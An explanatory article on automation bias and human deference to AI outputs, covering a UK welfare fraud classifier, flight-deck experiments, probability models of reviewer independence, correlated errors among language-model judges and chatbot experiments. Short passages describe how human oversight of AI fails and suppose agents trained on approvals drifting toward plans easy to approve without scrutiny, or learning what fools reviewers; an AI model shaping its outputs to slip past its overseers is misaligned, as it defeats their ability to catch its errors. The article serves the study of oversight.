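# Deference to AI in human oversight, and the rules against delegating judgment to the system

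## What human oversight is for and what deference means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person reviews what an AI system produces or does and has the power to correct, reject or stop it. Governments and companies rely on it as a safeguard in welfare offices, hospitals, software teams and the laboratories that build AI models. It works only if the reviewer forms their own view of the case. Some reviewers instead defer to the system, meaning they adopt its verdict because the system gave it. This leaves the system's errors in place even though a review formally took place. Psychologists have studied this tendency as automation bias since the 1990s, and lawmakers and developers now write rules against it.

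### A benefits officer and a fraud flag

New claimants of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) granted 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion, and estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of that. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of its screening software, a classifier that DWP trained on the outcomes of past advances calculates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The model cannot decline a request by itself, and DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard". This check before payment is different from a fraud investigation. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)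 records DWP's answer to Parliament in October 2026 that it uses no AI to refer claims directly for investigation.

The employee is the reviewer here. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, such as paying an advance that the model flagged. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the system's output. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, such as turning away an honest claimant because of a mistaken flag. Underreliance is rejecting a correct output, such as paying a fraudster whom the model flagged. The core of the job is evaluative judgment, which means deciding whether something is good, right, safe or acceptable. Typing in a payment only carries out a task, while deciding whether the claimant's story is credible and whether the evidence is good enough to refuse a person money for the rent requires evaluative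 judgment.

A review is an independent check when its result depends on the facts of the case and not only on the system's output. To support this, DWP does not show the officer a risk score or disclose that the model made the referral, and it mixes a control group into the referrals. An officer can hardly defer to an output they cannot see. They may still guess that a case was referred for a reason, and how reliable that guess is depends on the proportion of control cases among the referrals.

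Hiding the flag from officers also helps DWP measure how good the model is. DWP compared officers' decisions on flagged requests with their decisions on control cases and found the model about three times more effective than random selection at identifying fraud risk. If officers had known which requests were flagged and followed the flag, that ratio would have risen without any improvement in the model. Hiding the flag also helps reveal bias. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment from July 2025, found that the model referred people in some age groups more often than 35-to-44-year-olds, although officers judged those referrals correct less often. DWP decided to retrain the model. Officers who deferred to the flag would have confirmed those referrals and hidden the problem.

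Outsiders cannot tell how often the officers agree with the model, because DWP withholds how widely it uses the model and they don't have the number of referrals. DWP did tell MPs in a letter that staff rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, for a direct saving of less than £5 million. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department was testing another model, to pick Universal Credit claims for review, and again said that staff would make all the decisions.

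### Oversight in training and in use

The benefits officer oversees a system in use, but people also oversee AI systems in training, where their judgments shape the model itself. Raters compare a language model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. Testers also evaluate the model for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed, companies and governments base release decisions partly on such evaluations. A rater who rewards a fluent mistake can affect everyone who later uses the model, whereas an officer's lapse affects one claimant. Raters also face work that they cannot easily judge unaided, such as a long proof or thousands of lines of code. Researchers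 call the methods meant to help them scalable oversight. Some of these methods give the rater an AI assistant, which is another system the rater may defer to.

In use, the reviewer may be an ordinary user who approves the actions of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and may edit files or spend money. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that this user wants the job finished but also has to police it. As the agent keeps asking for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which practitioners call approval fatigue. The amount of work to review can be large. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a press report that an agent system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week, with human review still in place. It adds that this figure doesn't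 show how thorough the reviews were or whether they changed any verdict.

Developers can also use users' approvals to train the agent. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that could follow, in which tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim, the developer counts the approvals as successes, and training pushes the agent toward plans that are even easier to approve without careful review. They did not measure this effect.

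### Deference and the things it resembles

A reviewer defers to a system when they adopt its verdict because the system gave it, without weighing the case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's institutions, says in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if an operator accepts an output primarily because a machine made it, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the system's decisions and "effective" only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, so a person's mere presence doesn't meet either definition.

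Because deference is defined by a person's reasons for following a system, agreement alone cannot establish it. The EDPS describes police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but often followed the tool, and the EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias. But officers would also have followed it often if they had weighed each case and found the tool mostly right.

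Reliance of that kind can be justified. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes good reliance as trust that matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand. Some experimenters measure it by whether people accept right advice and whether they override wrong advice. Both measurements are necessary. Suppose a model is right in 95 cases out of 100. An officer who overrides it five times could be right in all 100 cases, or in only 90 if all five overrides replace right answers with wrong ones. An officer who never overrides it is right in 95, which may well be better than the officer could do alone. So deference and accuracy can go together. Reliance is justified when the trust has a basis, such as a tested record on similar cases, and gives way when the facts of a case clearly point the other way.

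Inattention also differs from deference, because an inattentive reviewer has not adopted anyone's verdict. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI agents, describes how a user can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to details that need human judgment. A benefits officer who clicks through the queue at the end of a long shift would do the same if no model were involved. A reviewer can defer even while paying full attention. An officer who saw the model's flag might read every document, notice that the papers support the claimant, and still decline the request on the assumption that the flag reflects something the officer missed.

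In practice, inattention and deference overlap. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the human-factors research, treats complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Distinguishing inattention from deference still matters when choosing a remedy, because a rest break may restore attention but will do little for a reviewer who reads carefully and then defers to the system.

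Some reviewers see the error but have no power to object. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in the UK, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so the algorithm's grades could stand whether or not anyone in the group deferred to them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes similar gaps in software work, where the person in the workflow may see too little, arrive too late or have no authority to stop it. The case is less clear when an operator has authority on paper but doesn't use it for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right.

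### Automation bias, from the control room to the chatbot

The worry is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, chiefly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring and that automation leaves them unfit to take over. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because an operator can copy figures into it without taking them in. Manual skill also fades without use. So does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, because efficient recall depends on frequent use. Bainbridge reported a concern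 that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure that it works. The operator cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was inadequate for the decision, the operator has no good way to choose between the computer's answer and their own. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task". The argument is strongest for fast processes in which the person and the machine work from the same data. A benefits officer has more time and may have documents that the classifier did not use, so a real check is still possible.

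In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave the name "automation bias" to the errors people make when automated cues replace their own vigilant search for information (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*). The term now usually means the tendency behind those errors, which is to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. An error of commission is following wrong advice from a system, as when an officer declines an honest request because of a false flag. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Officers in the DWP scheme have little chance to catch problems the system misses, because the department approves some requests automatically and no officer looks at them.

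Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment that produced both errors. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aided students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate. Over 100 events, they averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for the unaided students. But they missed an average of 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

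The aided students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when the true figure was 94%. Using it was reasonable over the session as a whole. But their low estimate did not keep them from unreasonably obeying the aid when it contradicted an instrument they knew to be accurate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), the current official summary, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Bainbridge worried about the loss of practice, and the report cites one study in which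 clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Long-term evidence is scarce, and researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in real life.

Early research is mixed on whether reviewers' deference to automation can be prevented. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in novices or in experts. Yet Mosier and colleagues found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, although this does not prove that imposing accountability would have the same effect. Some lawmakers and developers have gone further than training and instructions by adopting what can be called a non-delegation rule, which reserves a class of judgments for a human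 and forbids letting the system's output settle them. Under such a rule, a benefits office could use a flag from the system to choose which requests to examine, but could not give the flag as its reason for refusing one.

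## Why a reviewer who defers adds no check

A benefits office that forbids officers to refuse a payment just because it was flagged gives up a quick way of deciding. The rule is worth the slower decisions only if the officers' own verdicts contain information that the flag does not. Probability theory gives an exact condition for when they contain none.

Take an office that, unlike DWP, shows its officers the flag. Let T be the truth about a request (fraudulent or honest), A the system's output (flagged or not) and H the officer's verdict (decline or pay). If the officer defers, the truth affects the verdict only through the flag:

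P(H | A, T) = P(H | A)

Among the requests the model flags, an officer who defers to it is as likely to decline an honest claimant as a fraudulent one. If T is whether the claimant is honest, A is the model's flag and H is the officer's decision, Bayes' rule then gives P(T | A, H) = P(T | A). A manager who already knows that the model flagged a request therefore learns nothing more about the claimant from the officer's decision.

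This holds even if the officer doesn't copy the flag every time. In *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople should weigh experts who disagree, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proved it for two experts who believe the same claim. Their combined evidence is the first expert's evidence multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability that the second agrees if the claim is true, divided by the probability that the second agrees if it is false. A follower who is equally likely to agree in both cases, whether 80% or 40% of the time, has a ratio of one and adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

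Goldman also describes two ways the second expert can add something. They may reach the belief independently, as another eyewitness would. Or they may listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only if those objections fail. So a reviewer who has seen the system's output can still act as a check, as long as they would have rejected it if it were wrong.

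*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower might, for example, add evidence by choosing whom to follow, since a careful person's trust counts in a source's favour. But an office that has already measured its model's error rate learns little from an officer's trust in the model, and that trust has no bearing on whether a particular claimant is honest.

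### A worked example

Most reviewers defer in some cases and judge others for themselves. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that a reviewer catches when judging alone, and r the share of cases in which the reviewer defers. The share of all cases in which an error gets through is:

errors that pass = e × (1 − (1 − r)d)

The more often a reviewer defers to the system, the fewer of its errors they catch. A reviewer who would catch 80% of errors on their own but defers in 90% of cases catches only 8%, assuming they defer equally often on right and wrong outputs. A reviewer who defers mainly where the system is strong will catch more than this, and one who defers mainly on difficult cases will probably catch less.

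Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 (5%) wrong. A reviewer who judges every case independently catches 80% of the errors but also wrongly overrides 4% of the 9,500 correct outputs. The table compares this reviewer with an equally skilled one who defers in 90% of cases.

| | No review | Independent review | Review with 90% deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System errors that pass | 500 | 100 | 460 |
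| Wrong overrides added | 0 | 380 | 38 |
| Cost if a missed error counts ten times as much as a wrong override | 5,000 | 1,380 | 4,638 |
| Cost if both count the same | 500 | 480 | 498 |
| Agreement rate | – | 92.2% | 99.2% |

An approval from the independent reviewer raises the probability that an output is correct from 95% to 98.9%. An approval from the deferring reviewer looks the same in the file but raises the probability only to 95.4%.

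### When a check is worth having

If a missed error counts ten times as much as a wrong override, independent review lowers the weighted total of mistakes by 3,620, and deferential review lowers it by 362, a tenth as much. If the two mistakes count equally, even independent review prevents a net 20 mistakes, or one for every 500 cases reviewed, which would rarely justify the reviewer's salary. If the system's error rate fell to 1%, the same independent reviewer would do harm under equal weights, because review would leave 20 errors and add 396 wrong overrides, while the system alone would make 100 errors. Review would still be worthwhile if errors counted ten times as much, since the weighted total would be 596 with review and 1,000 without it.

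The value of a check depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on the reviewer's skill. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves a general version of this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A reviewer's knowledge has value for a decision only if it can change which action is best. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disease at 40% and a radiologist's reading raises it to 60%. If a missed disease and a needless treatment are equally bad, the threshold for treating is 50%, so the reading changes the decision. If a missed disease is five times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold is about 17% and the doctor should treat with or without the reading. If a needless treatment is five times as bad as a missed disease, the threshold is about 83% and the doctor should not treat in either case.

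Shah and colleagues tested this with a chest X-ray classifier and five radiologists, who each read 500 images for five conditions. When all errors counted equally, the readings that improved the model's predictions most also tended to be the most valuable for the decision, for every radiologist and every condition. When needless treatment counted five times as heavily, the radiologists knew just as much, but for 18 of the 25 radiologist-condition pairs, their readings had no estimated value for any decision. Even among the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, 97.4% of the readings would not have changed the action. An office that sends its reviewers the cases where they disagree most with the system may therefore waste much of their time.

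### What agreement rates hide

A manager cannot tell from agreement rates alone which reviewer is checking. Here, one reviewer agrees with the system in 92.2% of cases, and the reviewer who defers agrees in 99.2%. A perfect reviewer would agree in 95%, because this system is wrong in 5% of cases. If the system were wrong in only 0.8% of cases, a perfect reviewer would also agree in 99.2%.

A manager can learn more from the agreement rate by also knowing the error rate. The deferring reviewer made 78 overrides, which corrected at most 78 of the 500 errors, so at least 422 got through. Ghanem (2026) recommends this comparison between a reviewer's override rate and the machine's measured error rate in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security. On this view, someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it, whatever the procedure states.

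A lower agreement rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is exercising judgment. Someone who overrides 7.8% of outputs at random also agrees in 92.2% of cases, but catches only 39 errors and wrongly overrides 741 correct outputs. Checking whether a reviewer's overrides are right isn't enough either. In the example, about 51% are right for both reviewers, because deference reduces right and wrong overrides in about the same proportion. The reviewers differ in how many of the errors they catch, which an office can measure only if it knows where some of the errors are. Ghanem suggests planting known errors among the cases and recording how many the reviewer finds.

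Near-total approval can also mean that oversight is working. The forum post *rubber stamp errors* distinguishes a powerless rubber stamp, where the subordinate really decides, from a powerful one, where the possibility of refusal keeps the subordinate from proposing anything unacceptable. An AI system could respond to the possibility of refusal if its developer trained it on its reviewers' refusals. But it would then learn what its reviewers accept, which differs from what is right wherever the reviewers are easy to fool.

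### Errors that reviewer and system share

A reviewer who never defers may still miss the system's errors, because the cases that are difficult for the system are often difficult for people too. Ghanem describes this with a model from the 1980s literature on software reliability. Let b(x) be the probability that the system makes an error on case x, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses it. The share of cases in which an error gets through is then:

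(average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

If the system and the reviewer fail independently, the covariance is zero and multiplying their average failure rates gives the correct rate of uncaught errors. Suppose instead that 300 of the system's 500 errors fall among 1,000 hard cases and 200 among 9,000 routine ones, and that the reviewer misses 65% of errors in hard cases and 15% in routine ones. The reviewer's average miss rate over all cases is still 20%, but 225 errors get through (195 hard and 30 routine) instead of 100. The reviewer therefore misses 45% of the system's errors, but would miss only 20% if the errors were spread evenly over the cases. Ghanem calls the ratio between these two miss rates, here 2.25, the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of one indicates independence.

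A reviewer's independence therefore depends on which system they are reviewing, and the same reviewer may be a good check on one system and a poor check on another. Ghanem also expects the ratio to rise when reviewers see the machine's verdict before recording their own, but presents this as a hypothesis and reports no new experiment.

One reason a person and an AI can make the same errors is that they rely on the same evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) treats evidence as a collection of cues. A person and an AI that both rely on the standard textbook derivation will have many cues in common, and if the person already holds half of the AI's cues, only half of its evidence is new to them. A more capable AI does not necessarily help, because if it only samples more cues from the same pool, the expected share that the person already holds stays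 the same.

People who overlook this overlap count the same evidence twice. Suppose a missing payslip triples the odds of fraud. An officer who starts from even odds and notices the gap should put the probability of fraud at 75%. If the model flags the case because of the same payslip and the officer treats the flag as separate evidence, the officer triples the odds again and reaches 90%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that extra information never worsens an ideal reasoner's decisions but can worsen those of people who misjudge how much their evidence depends on the AI's.

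The reviewer and the system can also share a framing. If an office has both check only whether a bank statement matches the declared income, neither check will reveal that the test is unfair to people paid in cash. Ghanem makes the same point about software tests, which compare a program with its specification and so cannot reveal that the specification is wrong.

Adding reviewers adds no check if they all defer to the same model. Suppose a caseworker, a supervisor and an auditor each ask the model about a claim and sign what it recommends. The file then has three signatures, but the only evaluation is the model's. Goldman compares such groups to a guru's followers, whose number adds nothing to the guru's opinion. The philosopher Barnett argues that if one could be certain in advance that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief would be worth only as much as one thinker's.

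When the agreement is only partial, a formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three officials, φ is one, so the effective number is also one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the number above about 2.6.

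All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99%. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people differ. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, but better models may not be more independent. Ghanem cites research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

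### Deferring against one's own judgment

Deference loses information, and philosophers ask whether it is also a failure on the reviewer's part. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives the example of a person who defers completely to the local weather forecaster, so that if the forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, the person does too. This seems harmless because, unlike a reviewer, the person has not been appointed to check the forecaster's judgment.

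In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they regard as negligence, an operator follows the system without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the operator has attended to that evidence and follows the system anyway. This involves what they call epistemic deference, which means treating another agent's judgment as more authoritative than one's own simply because it comes from that agent.

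Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias compromises the operator's autonomy. In their example, a system classifies a lung nodule as benign, but an experienced radiologist sees irregular edges and knows that the patient has a long history of smoking. The radiologist thinks the nodule is probably not benign, yet discharges the patient on the assumption that the system must know better. They hold that this action is not fully self-governed because it conflicts with the radiologist's own belief. They concede that the argument covers only confident operators, since an unsure radiologist who sincerely thinks the system is more reliable can defer without contradiction. For unsure operators, they look at trust over time and argue that someone whose trust never falls as the system's mistakes accumulate is no longer properly exercising the capacity to revise their beliefs. They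 also blame institutions. If an office demands a long justification for every override and none for agreement, its staff may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

A further argument is that when a decision can gravely harm someone, the operator owes a justification based on that person's case. An operator who defers despite signs of a mistake can only say that the system is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of keeping a human in the process, which is to treat recommendations as open to challenge. They find an error made this way more troubling than the same error by a system with explicit authority to decide alone. The argument is persuasive where an institution has promised human judgment, but less so where the human is there only to raise accuracy, because the person affected then loses only that accuracy.

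Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an unsure reviewer who follows a better system can still be biased. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, sees a high-risk score, and knows that the system's data underrepresent people with irregular gig income. An officer who defers because the system is usually accurate ignores a specific reason to doubt it in this case. The example works because the officer has such a reason, but their use of experimental evidence is less convincing. They cite a study in which pathologists abandoned their own estimates for an AI's 67 times, improving the result 29 times and worsening it 38 times, and they count the 38 as bias. The pathologists may have had equally good grounds for trusting the AI in both groups of cases, and the outcome alone doesn't show whether that trust was reasonable.

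Jovchevski and colleagues exclude people who follow a system to protect themselves. They mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of risk-assessment tools but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. But a verdict that depends on the tool alone adds no information for checking the tool, whether the judge trusts the tool or fears the consequences of departing from it.

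### Formal and real authority

Deference can also be a sensible response to a reviewer's workload. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a boss and a subordinate each spend effort on learning which project is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and then picks the project that is best for the boss, worth B. Otherwise the boss approves whatever the subordinate proposes. The subordinate has a proposal with probability e, and it is worth αB to the boss on average, where α measures how well their interests match. The boss's expected payoff is:

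E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − the cost of the boss's effort

The boss does best to keep investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals the gain from it, which is (1 − αe)B. If αe rises from 0.80 to 0.95, that gain falls from 0.20B to 0.05B. Likewise, the better an AI system is, the less a reviewer gains by looking closely. Overload and urgency also discourage investigation, because they make it harder. The reviewer keeps formal authority throughout, but the system has real authority in every case the reviewer does not investigate.

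Much of the model concerns how close supervision discourages a subordinate's initiative, which has no obvious counterpart in a fraud classifier. The problem may also be worse with AI than in the model, because the model's boss bears the loss from a bad project, whereas a wrongly refused benefits claim leaves the claimant, not the benefits officer, without rent money. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would be harmful, an uninformed boss can still withhold approval until the subordinate supplies verifiable information that rules those projects out.

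### Approving an output and understanding it

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a position paper on AI agents, addresses what a reviewer should demand before approving. Lumbroso calls language cybernetic when it serves to bring about an action and epistemic when it conveys an understanding that the listener can check. When an agent reports that it kept the newer version of a file, the same sentence may be a true account of a choice, or it may only sound like one and serve to get approval. A reviewer can approve the report without understanding anything about the choice, and many forms of human oversight require only that approval.

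Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content", meaning the reviewer would have approved any output. The proposed remedy is to record, with every consequential choice, the condition that would have reversed it. A benefits officer might write, "Paid, because the tenancy agreement is in the claimant's name; I would have declined if it were in someone else's." The stated condition may be false, but a third party can test it.

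Lumbroso proposes a two-step test for AI agents. A second reader sees only the record of a decision and predicts whether a given change to the task would reverse it. Someone then runs the same model, without the record, on the original and altered tasks to check the prediction. An organisation could compare the share of correct predictions with its approval rate. Lumbroso has not yet run the test, and notes that nobody can rerun a judge in the same way, although an office could give its officers altered cases. Useful reversing conditions, meaning changes that would reverse a decision, may also be hard to obtain. Lumbroso audited ten entries from live use that should have named one, and all ten gave the consequences of being wrong instead.

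Lumbroso's main cautionary case shows that reviewers who depart from a system may still judge badly. Virginia used a risk score to recommend some nonviolent offenders for alternatives to prison, and judges could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason. A study by Stevenson and Doleac found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than white defendants. Judges did not have to explain the difference in individual files, so it became visible only in the statistics. Lumbroso acknowledges that requiring reasons might not have narrowed the gap, since people can invent reasons afterwards.

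### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

If a system is right more often than its reviewer, it is irrational not to follow it when the reviewer wants the most probable answer to a single question and has no special reason for doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks they cannot verify, and that human intervention may even be undesirable in such cases.

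An office, by contrast, needs to know how well the system and the reviewer perform together. Suppose the system is again right in 95% of 10,000 yes-or-no cases. The reviewer, judging alone, is right in 90% of the cases the system gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, or 88.5% overall. They disagree in 1,250 cases, and the system is right in 950 of those, or 76%. A reviewer who wants to believe the truth should side with the system every time. But if a wrong override does one unit of harm and a missed error does ten, following the system in those 1,250 cases does 3,000 units of harm and overriding it does 950, so the less accurate reviewer is still a valuable check. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the objection succeeds, because overriding would add 950 mistakes to remove 300.

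A less accurate person may also know things that the system does not. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) examined emergency doctors' decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They paired patients whose recorded data were nearly identical, repeatedly swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs at random, and checked whether the real decisions fitted the outcomes better than the swapped ones. If the doctors had added only noise to the recorded data, swapping should have made little difference. They found strong evidence that the decisions contained information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to the actions of college advisers. Because the test checks whether a human decision is independent of the truth once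 the recorded data are known, an office can use it on its own records to check the condition at the start of this section.

The case for deference also depends on the system's track record, which deference can make unreliable. Suppose fraudsters change their methods and the error rate of the system in the first example rises from 5% to 15%. The independent reviewer's agreement rate falls from 92.2% to 84.6%, a drop that would alert any manager who was watching. The rate for the reviewer who defers in 90% of cases falls only from 99.2% to 98.5%, and the rate for a reviewer who always defers stays at 100%. If the office measures the model's accuracy by its reviewers' decisions, as DWP does, it will miss the decline in that measure too. A reviewer who relies on the system's record therefore needs someone else to keep judging cases independently of the system.

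A reviewer who judges independently need not review every case. Ghanem would let a system act without case-by-case approval where people can reverse its actions, where an independent test exists, or where there are so many cases that review would become rubber-stamping. Ghanem predicts that in those cases auditing a sample catches more errors than approving everything. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but the worked example shows why it is plausible. An office could have someone independently judge 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, chosen at random. It would expect to catch 40 errors and add 38 wrong overrides, the same as the deferring reviewer who signs all 10,000, and it would know which 9,000 outputs nobody had checked.

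## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Office staff rarely know which of a system's outputs were wrong, but experimenters do, because they set tasks with known answers, such as puzzles or invented patient cases, and plant mistakes in the advice.

### Counting overreliance and underreliance

In the standard design, some participants do the task alone and others do it with advice that is sometimes wrong. Researchers count how often people accept wrong advice (overreliance) and how often they reject correct advice (underreliance). Some experimenters also ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. In a workplace, this would be a decide-first rule, which requires reviewers to record a verdict before seeing the system's.

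The people working alone are an essential part of the design, because someone who accepts a wrong answer might have made the same mistake unaided. They also make it possible to work out when advice does more good than harm. Let a₀ be people's accuracy alone, a₊ their accuracy with right advice and a₋ their accuracy with wrong advice. If a share w of the advice is wrong, their average accuracy is:

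(1 − w) × a₊ + w × a₋

This is higher than a₀ as long as w is below (a₊ − a₀) / (a₊ − a₋), which can be called the break-even error rate. The calculation assumes that people rely on the advice to the same extent whatever the error rate.

Separating the cases in this way reconciles early results that look contradictory. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, reported that people doing a simulated flight task without an aid outperformed people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Yet in Skitka's report to NASA, apparently on the same experiment, the students with the aid had the higher total score. These findings can both be true, depending on which events one counts. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses and the unaided students 71.85, a gain of about 0.13 per event. On each event that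 the aid failed to announce, the aided students averaged about 0.38 fewer correct responses than the unaided students, so one such failure cancelled the benefit of about three events handled correctly.

The averages also hide large differences between students. Of the aided students, 23.1% followed all six of the aid's mistaken instructions, and only one followed none. The attention they saved did not make the aided students visibly better than the unaided group at the simultaneous steering task, and they found the session just as difficult.

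### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Unlike a cockpit aid, which only announces an event, a chatbot can give reasons for a wrong answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

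In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each time with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, although they opened it for only slightly more than half of the problems. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

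The 79.8% figure overstates how much people deferred. The faulty chatbot always gave the wrong answer that people tend to reach by themselves, and people working alone were wrong more than half the time, so many who followed it would have made the same mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person hands over one step and keeps control of the reasoning. Their experiment recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer without reading. The chatbot also raised average confidence to 77.0%, compared with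 65.3% for people working alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit did not noticeably increase reliance on the chatbot, though it cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. People under time pressure opened the chatbot slightly less often than those with unlimited time and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy depended mostly on the chatbot's quality. Those under time pressure got 71.3% of problems right when the chatbot was accurate and 12.1% when it was faulty, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time and no chatbot.

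Money and feedback made more difference. In a third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0% in the comparison group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones (92.2% against 87.6%). They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious of the chatbot. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Few reviewers at work get such immediate feedback on their decisions.

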